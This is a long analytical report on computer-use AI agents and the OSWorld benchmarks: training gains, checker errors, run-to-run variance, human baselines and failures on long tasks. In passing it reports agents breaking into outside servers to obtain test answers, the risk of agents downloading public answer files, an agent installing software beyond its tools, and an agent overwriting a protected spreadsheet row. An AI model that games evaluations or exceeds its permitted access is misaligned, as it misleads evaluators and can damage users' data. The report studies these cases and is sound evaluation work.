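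| Starting model | Specialised model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OpenCUA-72B | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | OpenCUA-32B | OSWorld-Verified | 3.9 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | OpenCUA-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 10.3 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | EvoCUA-32B | OSWorld-Verified | 41.0 | 56.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Mate-27B | OSWorld-Verified | 52.5 | 77.0 | 24.5 |
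| Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Mate-27B | Windows Agent Arena | 47.1 | 66.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | UI-Mate-9B | Windows Agent Arena | 37.5 | 61.7 | 24.2 |

Training helped in every case, as GUI data had helped CogAgent. But these comparisons do not show which part of the training mattered, and the 40-point gain may overstate how much skill OpenCUA-72B acquired. The model it was trained from scored lower than a program that always answers FAIL, so some of the gain may come from learning the required output format.

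Better pointing does not explain all of the gain from computer-use training. The general model Qwen2.5-VL-32B hit 39.4% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, while OpenCUA's version of Qwen2-VL-7B hit 23.7%. But on OSWorld-Verified, OpenCUA's model finished 23.1% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-32B finished 3.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from planning and noticing mistakes.

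Small gains at each step also compound over a task. On the team's own offline test, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's step success from 64.8% to 79.1%. If a task took ten steps and each succeeded independently, that would raise whole-task success from about 1% to 10%.

The starting models have also improved. Without specialised training, Qwen3.6-27B scores 47.5 points higher than the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a bigger gain than specialised training gave any model in the table.

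### Which class has led?

In July 2025, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a specialised model, completed 30.5% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, completed 35.6%. The next table compares the best model of each class in the maintainers' tests, which allowed 100 steps and no separate channel for code.

| By the end of | Best specialised model | Score (%) | Best general model | Score (%) |
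|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | 34.8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4 |
| October 2025 | DeepMiner-Mano-72B | 53.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 |
| January 2026 | DeepMiner-Mano-72B | 53.9 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 |
| July 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7 |
| 7 August 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 |

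The month-end figures don't show a brief lead by specialised models in October 2025. OpenCUA-72B entered the table on 1 October with 45.0% and UI-TARS-2 on 14 October with 53.1%, both ahead of every general model listed at the time. The maintainers added Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late September, on 31 October.

Holo3's lead lasted longer. It entered the table in April 2026, 8.3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored 72.1% in March. According to H Company's model card, *Holo3 35B A3B*, the model was built from the general model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. H Company trained it with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, using both synthetic and human-annotated data.

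Much of the practice took place in business software invented for training, such as an online shop, a customer database and an email inbox (*Introducing Holo4*). H Company credits its training process for Holo3's lead over the Qwen3.5 models, but it ran those comparisons itself.

General models overtook Holo3 within months. The maintainers' table lists no newer specialised model, so the August gap of 5.6 points may overstate the general models' lead. That gap is also between a small open model and a commercial one of unknown size.

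### Cost and control

A specialised model that is not the best can still be worth using if it is smaller or cheaper. Holo3 has 3 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.6, and H Company advertised the Holo3 series at a tenth of the cost of leading commercial models.

Open weights let an organisation run the agent on its own machines, so screenshots of medical records or accounts need not leave them. H Company's licence for the 35B Holo3 model allows commercial use, but its licence for the 122B version does not. *Holo3.1* added models with as few as 0.8 billion parameters for cheap, private use.

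Running an agent locally can be slow. Tencent's 9B model, compressed to about 7 gigabytes, takes 10 to 20 seconds per step on a single Mac. The 27B version takes 2 to 3 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Compression can also lower accuracy. When ByteDance compressed UI-TARS-2, its time per step fell from 4.0 to 2.5 seconds, but its OSWorld score fell from 47.5% to 44.4%.

### Unfamiliar software

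A specialised model might simply have learned the programs its benchmark uses. Tencent compared agents on three benchmarks, including its own OSWorkerBench, which has 100 long office tasks across 41 applications. An agent passes an OSWorkerBench task only if it meets every condition. The figures are percentages, and the classes are Tencent's.

| Model | Class | OSWorld-Verified | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorkerBench |
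|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 83.4 | 69.3 | 62.0 |
| UI-Mate-27B | Specialised | 77.0 | 66.2 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 73.1 | 63.3 | 40.7 |
| ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | Specialised | 68.7 | 38.1 | 16.3 |
| UI-Mate-9B | Specialised | 66.2 | 61.7 | 34.0 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Specialised | 56.7 | 56.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | General | 52.5 | 47.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | – | 37.5 | 5.1 |

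Tencent's developers warn that benchmark tables compare whole systems, which differ in architecture, training data and harness. The tables therefore do not isolate the effect of specialisation. For example, keeping an agent's earlier reasoning in its input raised the score of one version of UI-Mate by 3.4 points without further training.

UI-Mate-27B beat Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on two of the benchmarks and tied with it on OSWorkerBench. It was 6.4 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified but 21 points behind on OSWorkerBench. The 21-point gap is notable because Tencent built OSWorkerBench and might be expected to have suitable training data.

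Other specialised models with high OSWorld scores had little or no advantage over general models on other tests. ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.7% on OSWorld-Verified, but on Windows it beat the original Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.6 points, or about one task. EvoCUA-32B scored higher than Qwen3.6-27B on OSWorld-Verified but lower on OSWorkerBench.

Skills transfer to some extent between devices and operating systems. The last stage of UI-TARS-2's training was mostly in web browsers, and the model still improved on desktops and phones, although its earlier training had included both. Wang and colleagues found that recordings from Windows and Mac computers helped on Linux, but that recordings from the system being tested helped more. Sumyk and Kosovan got their best results by training a separate model for each operating system.

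AutoGLM-OS also did well outside OSWorld. On 180 office tasks that its developers adapted mainly from other benchmarks, it completed 43.3%, compared with 33.9% for o3 with the same tools. These tasks still involved documents, spreadsheets and slides, which OSWorld already covers.

A user can also give UI-Mate a recording of a task, which the harness turns into a list of subtasks and checks. On 33 OSWorkerBench tasks, this raised its success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. The recordings showed another agent completing the same tasks, so the result does not show that UI-Mate can apply a procedure to a new case. In a pilot with ten recordings of related tasks, the gains were too unstable for Tencent to report as a main result.

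## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Many comparisons between agents rest on differences of two to five points on OSWorld-Verified. Errors of that size can enter at every stage of evaluation, from the wording of a task to the number of runs. Anthropic, for example, added 5.8 points to one model's score by changing its own test software. Such errors cannot explain the rise from 12% to 86% since 2024, but they can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

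### What OSWorld's developers had to repair

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking their tasks before the first release in April 2024. By mid-2025, other groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, had reported about 300 problems. About ten people then spent two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab's account of them shows how a capable agent could fail a task because of problems in the benchmark.

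Some tasks had stopped working because websites changed. Speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task needed, and other sites had begun using CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors. The lab moved some tasks to similar sites and rewrote checks that relied on page layout.

Other instructions were ambiguous. A "purple background" could be light or dark. An agent told to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it was unavailable could reasonably report success or declare the task infeasible.

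Checkers also rejected correct work. The developers had marked a request to customise the VS Code background as infeasible because the built-in options were not enough, but agents could do it by installing an extension. In another task, the agent had to double-space two paragraphs and could reasonably either change the blank line between them or leave it alone.

The set-up could fail too. LibreOffice sometimes took a minute to open on a new virtual machine, and a script that pressed keys too early could leave the cursor in the wrong place before the agent started.

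Some testers had also altered the tasks, sometimes to get higher scores. The lab now runs agents on its own cloud machines to make results comparable.

The repairs make scores from before and after July 2025 hard to compare. When a broken task becomes solvable, scores rise even if the agents are no better. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the checkers and rewrote instructions only when it had to. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the update changed most of the instructions, and that about 10% had changed again since. Two "OSWorld-Verified" scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

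### Epoch AI's audit of the repaired tasks

Epoch AI examined the repaired benchmark when the best scores were still below 70%. One author classified all 361 tasks, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The shares below are approximate, and one task can count toward several of them.

| Feature | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A serious error makes the task invalid | 10% |
| The task depends on live data from the internet | 10% |
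| A terminal alone is enough | 15% |
| Commands and scripts can replace much of the GUI work | a further 30% |

In one faulty task, the agent must calculate a median price. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pick-up and return at noon, which isn't in the instruction.

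A high score on OSWorld doesn't necessarily show skill with a graphical interface, because agents can complete some tasks through a terminal or a script. For example, a short Python script can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the values above them. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for a spreadsheet task even though its harness provided no tool for running code. GPT-5.5 later finished 79.1% of OSWorld without seeing the screen, so newer agents can probably avoid the interface on more tasks than Epoch AI counted.

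Epoch AI found many instructions borderline ambiguous but did not give an exact share. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box is part of a group. One author thought the instruction was fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72%. The true share could be higher, since people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly.

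Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used OSWorld's checking scripts to rewrite its instructions to state the conditions for success explicitly. The average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5 in the Agent S3 framework, from 50.8% to 55.5% for Kimi K2.5, and from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Rewriting unclear instructions raised these agents' success rates by 3 to 10 points. Part of the gain may come from overly narrow checking scripts, because the rewritten instructions also specified which of several valid results the scripts would accept.

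### Correct runs that count as failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks wrongly record a run as a failure. They used 150 public runs from five benchmarks, all scored zero. The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, so they took place after the repairs. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of websites, WorkArena uses the business software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench asks research questions on the open web.

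GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. A majority vote settled disagreements among the people. For the other 46 runs, the team accepted the verdict that both models had given.

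| Benchmark | Runs | Checker wrong | Broken task | Wrong verdicts (%) | Unclear | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 | 5 | 122 |

The agent was not at fault in 15.3% of the failures. Checkers rejected correct work in 10.7% of the failed runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, one search engine returned an error and the next showed a CAPTCHA.

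The true rate of wrong verdicts is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0% for all five benchmarks and roughly 10% to 29% for OSWorld's 57 runs. The reviewers also differed. On the 104 runs they all labelled, which include the hardest cases, the two models and two human groups put the rate at between 7.7% and 20.2%.

Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% leaves about 51 failed tasks. If 17.5% of those were wrongly marked as failures, the errors would account for nine tasks, or about 2.5 points. The share of failures that are wrongly marked may well be higher for a strong agent, because a checker that rejects correct work can fail every agent, while genuine failures become rarer as agents improve.

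If the checkers for the 10% of tasks that Epoch AI judged invalid all rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score about 90%, which is about what the best framework already scores. This limit is approximate because some of the faulty checkers are too lenient.

### Undeserved passes

Dong and colleagues examined only runs scored as failures, so their study cannot show whether OSWorld scores are too low overall. Evidence of failed runs being scored as successes consists mostly of single cases.

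Epoch AI describes a task in which a spreadsheet is zoomed to 260% and the user wants it slightly smaller. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. On tasks that are impossible by design, an agent that gives up because it cannot find a menu earns the same point as one that correctly recognises that the feature doesn't exist.

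An agent could also cheat by downloading the answers, because OSWorld's virtual machines have internet access and the files that show the correct results are public. Epoch AI knew of no such case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the risk more seriously in *OSWorld-Pro* because of a recent security incident at OpenAI, in which they say agents broke into outside servers to get the answers to a test.

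Language models that replace checking scripts can be lenient too. On Online-Mind2Web, a GPT-4o judge scored OpenAI's Operator ten points higher than human judges did. An audit of passed runs, designed like the one by Dong and colleagues, would show whether the two kinds of error roughly cancel out.

### Judging the steps as well as the result

A success rate does not show why an agent failed. Dong and colleagues traced 39.3% of the 122 real failures to poor checking of results, such as repeating an action that had no effect, and 35.2% to planning errors. Only 13.9% came from errors in carrying out an action, such as a misplaced click. In one run, the agent clicked the same "ALL RESULTS" link 27 times although the screen did not change.

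Nvidia's OSWorld-Pro scores intermediate steps. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and the agent must complete each task's subgoals in order. Under OSWorld's scoring, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth can both receive zero.

Twenty-five annotators and reviewers labelled each step of recorded runs to test whether a model could do the scoring, producing 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours. They recorded the step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched their labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

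The table compares percentage scores on the two benchmarks. An agent passes an OSWorld-Pro task by completing every subgoal that people judged possible. The three columns on the right give scores by type of OSWorld-Pro task. Anthropic reported the OSWorld-Verified scores for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and the other two come from the maintainers.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro | Uncommon programs | Four or more programs | Other Linux systems |
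|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2 | 76.4 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 30.3 | 10.1 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 7.7 points lower on OSWorld-Pro than on OSWorld, but the gap may partly reflect OSWorld-Pro's different and harder tasks, not just its scoring. These tasks need 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. Scoring the same runs by both benchmarks' methods would separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scoring.

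MiniMax M3's 46-point drop is harder to dismiss. Unfamiliar systems can't fully explain it, because the model also did badly on uncommon programs in the standard system. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that it often clicked in the wrong place, such as missing a window's close button. A mismatch in the coordinate format, like the one that cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on PointerBench to 3.1%, could also cause these misclicks. Whatever the cause, the model's 75% score on OSWorld-Verified did not predict its performance on other Linux tasks.

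The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals than Opus 5 (93.1% against 85.6%), but Opus 5 finished slightly more whole tasks (75.7% against 74.8%). Success rates don't measure wasted effort. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5.

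Process-based scoring counts a subgoal as complete if the agent completed it at any step, so an agent that later undoes its work can keep the credit. Checking the final state would catch this.

### The same model in a repaired harness

Anthropic describes its revised OSWorld-Verified harness in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety. Anthropic fixed a fault in the screen-zoom tool that had affected turns with several actions, and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. After retesting an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it concluded that it had been underreporting that model's performance.

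The score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, according to Steel.dev's list, and a table in the trade publication R&D World (2026) also gives 85.4%. The gain of 5.8 points equals about 21 of the 361 tasks. A single before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the repair and how much from the extra room to reason.

The change also affects how much progress the next model seems to make. Mythos 5 scored 85.0% in the new harness, 5.4 points above Mythos Preview's score in the old harness but 0.4 points below its score in the new one.

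Independent tests can differ by even more. Moonshot AI and the benchmark's maintainers both measured 63.3% for Kimi K2.5, but Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured 50.8% over three runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, their result of 70.2% was within two points of the maintainers' figure.

### One run or several

Yutori's copy of the maintainers' table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for its many single-run entries because nobody measured their variation. For systems the maintainers ran more than once, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 2.2 points. Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs.

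If a typical system varies by 1.5 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$$

and about 95% of chance differences fall within 4.2 points. By that standard, the 2.6-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 is not enough to rank them. The estimate is rough, since the variation of the newest models could be smaller or larger.

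An average also fails to show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured this with a score called Pass^k, the probability that $k$ runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c_x$ of $n$ runs of task $x$, then

$$\text{Pass}^{\wedge}k = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[\binom{c_x}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

An agent that succeeds in two of three runs of a task scores 2/3 on that task at $k = 1$, the ordinary success rate, and 0 at $k = 3$. The table shows the results for three runs as percentages. The last column shows what the middle column would be if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent.

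| Agent | Average success | Success in all three runs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 13.1 |

Agents nearly always succeed on some tasks and nearly always fail on others, so their results vary much less between runs than they would if every task had the same chance of success. But they are still unreliable on many tasks. Over ten runs, GPT-5 in Agent S3 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. The second figure matters more to someone who needs an agent to repeat the same task, such as producing a report every morning.

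Removing the randomness in the models' choices did not make them solve tasks reliably. When each model always picked its most likely output, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen3-VL model in Agent S3.

Cosmetic changes to the screen that did not affect the tasks also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%, but Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

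### Who the humans were

The human score of 72.36% comes from Xie and colleagues' original study. According to Epoch AI, the testers were college students, who took a median of two minutes per task. A significant number of tasks took about 15 minutes, which Epoch AI attributes largely to learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. Epoch AI assumes their failures came from a mix of unclear instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks.

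The human score of about 72% comes from students who attempted the original OSWorld tasks, before the repairs of July 2025. XLANG Lab kept this score for OSWorld-Verified, so agents now attempt corrected tasks while the human score still includes failures on faulty ones.

Tasks that reject every answer could lower the students' score considerably. If a tenth of the original tasks had done so, the students' 72.36% success rate would mean they completed about 80% of the rest (72.36 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 80.4). An agent tested on fully repaired tasks would have to pass more than about 80%, not 72%, to do better than the students.

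OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's 75.0% with a human score of 72.4%, but that score came from students who were seeing the tasks for the first time, in programs that some of them did not know. The comparison is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do against an accountant who has used the same spreadsheet program for years. Some agents had also practised more than the students. For example, TheAGI Company trained OSAgent on OSWorld's own virtual machines.

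### Before comparing two scores

Reported scores can be compared only if they measure the same thing. Steel.dev once listed a score for Qwen3-VL-235B that came from OSWorld-G, a pointing test on which the model reached 66.7%. Its task success rate on OSWorld was 31.6%. The scores for OSWorld 2.0 are similarly confusing. Anthropic's system card gives Opus 5 a score of 70.57%, while the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard gives 44.33% for binary completion and 77.67% for partial score.

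Success rates also depend on the date of the task files, the step budget, the limit on output per turn, and whether the agent could run commands. Their reliability depends on the number of runs and on whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts. If the maintainers ran both models once under the same limits, a gap of less than about four points could be due to chance. If different groups ran them, the harness alone can add six points or more.

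Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% in the maintainers' table and 78.5% in Anthropic's revised harness. GPT-5.4's 75.0% falls between these scores, so ranking the two models would require running both several times in the same harness.

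## Why do agents still fail long tasks?

Agents get through much of a long task but often leave something wrong or missing, mainly because they lose track of details and do not check their work. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 completes about 83% of the tasks in a corrected version. In June 2026, the same model completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7% on a revised version of these longer tasks.

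### What makes the tasks long

XLANG Lab and its collaborators designed the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* to be long because their steps depend on one another, not because they repeat the same step. They estimate that 69.6% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. The tasks involve 2.44 applications or web services on average and include video editing, engineering drawings, purchase orders and visa forms.

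About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each program from tutorials and documentation, and took task ideas from online forums and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to use widely. The files and software are therefore realistic, but few of the tasks come directly from people who do such work for a living.

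The lab hosts its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. This avoids the site changes and CAPTCHAs that broke tasks in the original OSWorld, and lets the test software change things while the agent is working. In ten tasks, an email or chat message arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. Six tasks, which may overlap with those ten, test whether the agent asks for information that only the user has. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

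The checks examine only the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Scripts do most of the checking. Language models judge questions such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

Before accepting a task, the developers had two people complete it independently and several strong agents attempt it. The aim was to find correct solutions that the checks rejected and shortcuts that they wrongly accepted. For example, a check that covers only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route with the same stops.

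### One task: an expense claim

In one task on Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the agent has to work out what to do from the instruction "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system."

A guide to the reimbursement rules is already open on the screen. The agent needs to read it first to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload. The claim form is in an old web portal and requires employee details that the user has not supplied. The agent can find them in an expense report from an earlier claim.

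The evidence for the amounts is split between the user's email, which has the receipts and electronic tickets, and a bank account, which has the travel charges. The receipts are cluttered, so the agent has to pick out the right figure and compare it with the bank record. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes the claim, and the agent then has to revisit earlier decisions. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent cannot resolve from the files, so it should ask the user. Finally, it has to attach the documents, review the form and submit it.

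The task is difficult because the agent has to take the rules, the employee details, the amounts and the late correction from different places and get all of them right in the same form, though little of this requires much skill with a mouse.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost some exact details of the daily allowances and attachments. Although it had read the rules and checked the bank charges, it did not check the finished form against them.

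### The first results

The developers gave each model screenshots and a limit of 500 steps. Some runs, including all of GPT-5.5's, allowed several actions per step and are labelled "batched" in the table. Costs and token counts are averages per task, and the last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the binary completion rate.

| Model | Actions | Binary completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Output tokens | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished task |
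|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 224,000 | $72.4 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5 | 49.3 | 259,500 | $76.1 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 150,000 | $33.6 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9 | 49.1 | 150,500 | $35.8 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 37,100 | $25.5 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3 | 41.5 | 185,900 | $22.3 | $269 |
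| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6 | 22.3 | 70,800 | $2.4 | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Single | 4.6 | 22.1 | 63,000 | $6.6 | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8 | 21.5 | 28,900 | $3.8 | $136 |

An attempt by Opus 4.8 costs about as much as 1.6 hours of work at $45 an hour, and about four in five attempts leave something for a person to fix. MiniMax M3 has the lowest cost per finished task, at $52, but it finished only five of the 108 tasks, probably among the easiest. A user with a harder task would not get it done for that price.

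The models differ more in how often they finish tasks than in how far they get on the ones they don't finish. Opus 4.8's finished tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score of 54.8%. The remaining 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish, so it earned about 43% of the credit on those tasks, compared with 42% for GPT-5.5. Both models typically stopped well short on unfinished tasks, rather than missing one last check.

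The choice of measure affects the ranking. Steel.dev ranks models by partial score, which puts GPT-5.5 just above Opus 4.7, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, which puts GPT-5.5 below Opus 4.7.

### More tokens and more steps

Higher completion rates required disproportionately more output tokens. GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% binary completion using about 2,900 tokens per percentage point. Each further point up to Opus 4.7's 18.2% took about 22,000 tokens, and each point from there to Opus 4.8's 20.6% took about 31,000. These figures are only a rough guide because they compare different models, and OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently.

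Raising Sonnet 4.6's reasoning from medium to the maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the number of tasks it finished fell from ten to nine out of 108. The cost of testing all the tasks rose from about $1,550 to $2,410.

Allowing more steps had a similar limit. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores as percentages under three step budgets. Yutori supplied the scores for its own model, Navigator n2.

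| Model | Actions | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator n2 | Batched | 45.5 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 46.7 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 20.3 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 20.0 | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 8.2 | 16.6 | 22.3 |

Models that take one action per step need a large step budget to get through a task. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing after 150 steps, and its binary completion was 13.0% under all three budgets. It used 95 steps on average, so it usually stopped before reaching the limit, with most of its tasks unfinished.

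### Longer tasks, fewer finished

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the developers' comparison finished more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. None finished any task longer than that, although partial scores stayed high.

The exact cut-off is uncertain because each range of lengths contains only some of the 108 tasks. If the longest group had 18 tasks, a model that normally finished 13% of tasks would still have about an 8% chance of finishing none. But the overall decline is consistent with compounding errors, and a longer task gives an agent more to remember and more chances to make a mistake.

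Short tasks can also be hard for agents. The developers called a task easy for agents if the models' average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Among tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. This group is small, but it includes work that people find trivial, such as closing a moving pop-up or visually checking whether an edited video is right. In software engineering, by contrast, the time a task takes a person is a good guide to whether an agent will succeed.

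### Lost details, missed messages and unchecked work

The developers read the agents' runs and concluded that the agents failed because they lost track of constraints in the instruction, such as a required file format, or overlooked information that appeared later. They rarely found basic clicking or coding to be the main problem.

For example, in a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers again. Agents often treated the messages as irrelevant and kept following the old rules. They seldom reversed a decision after seeing new evidence.

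Some agents also guessed instead of asking the user for missing information. In a visa application task, weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence.

Memory is another likely cause. An agent may read an amount at step 20 and need to enter it in a form at step 300. If the amount is recorded only in the model's earlier reasoning, or in a summary of it, the agent can lose the exact number by then. Dong and colleagues' study of shorter tasks also found that poor checking was a leading cause of failure.

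Other failures had more specific causes. On a hotel booking page, a pop-up kept moving while the agent was deciding where to click, so the click landed where the close button had been. In a computer-aided design task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

Missed messages and unasked questions can explain only a minority of the failures. Opus 4.8 left about 86 tasks unfinished, but only ten tasks change while the agent works, and six require it to ask the user something. Many more tasks depend on finding information that the instruction does not state (43), keeping track of many items (43) or resolving conflicting records (39), and a task can involve several of these.

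To test whether these demands caused the failures, the developers labelled each run according to whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never reached it. They concluded that agents were weakest at recovering and keeping track of information that was not in front of them. The raw scores support this conclusion less clearly. Opus 4.7's partial score was 43.9% on tasks that needed visual precision, lower than its 45.1% on tasks that changed midway, where GPT-5.5 scored 46.2%.

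### Little effort goes into repairs

The developers also classified what agents were doing in each group of five steps. Agents spent 15.5% of their effort working out what was on the screen, 13.8% working out how a tool behaved, and 9.8% checking results. Every model spent less than 7% recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

The developers suggest that more monitoring and self-repair would bring large gains, which is plausible but untested. Agents that spend a small share of their time on repairs may be failing to notice their mistakes, or they may be making few. The developers did not measure how much time people spend on repairs during the same tasks, or test an agent prompted or trained to monitor and repair its work more. The finding is most convincing alongside the individual runs, in which agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

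Models also failed in different ways depending on how they worked. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs. In the purchase-order task, it edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on code and about 37% on the GUI. It kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval in another system.

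GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks, Opus 4.7 on 31%, and MiniMax M3 on 45%. MiniMax M3 also spent a larger share of its effort than the other models, 24%, on what the developers call churn, such as wavering between code and the GUI. The comparison does not show that committing to one approach would help, since it uses one run per model and a weaker model may waver because it is already failing.

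### Damage along the way

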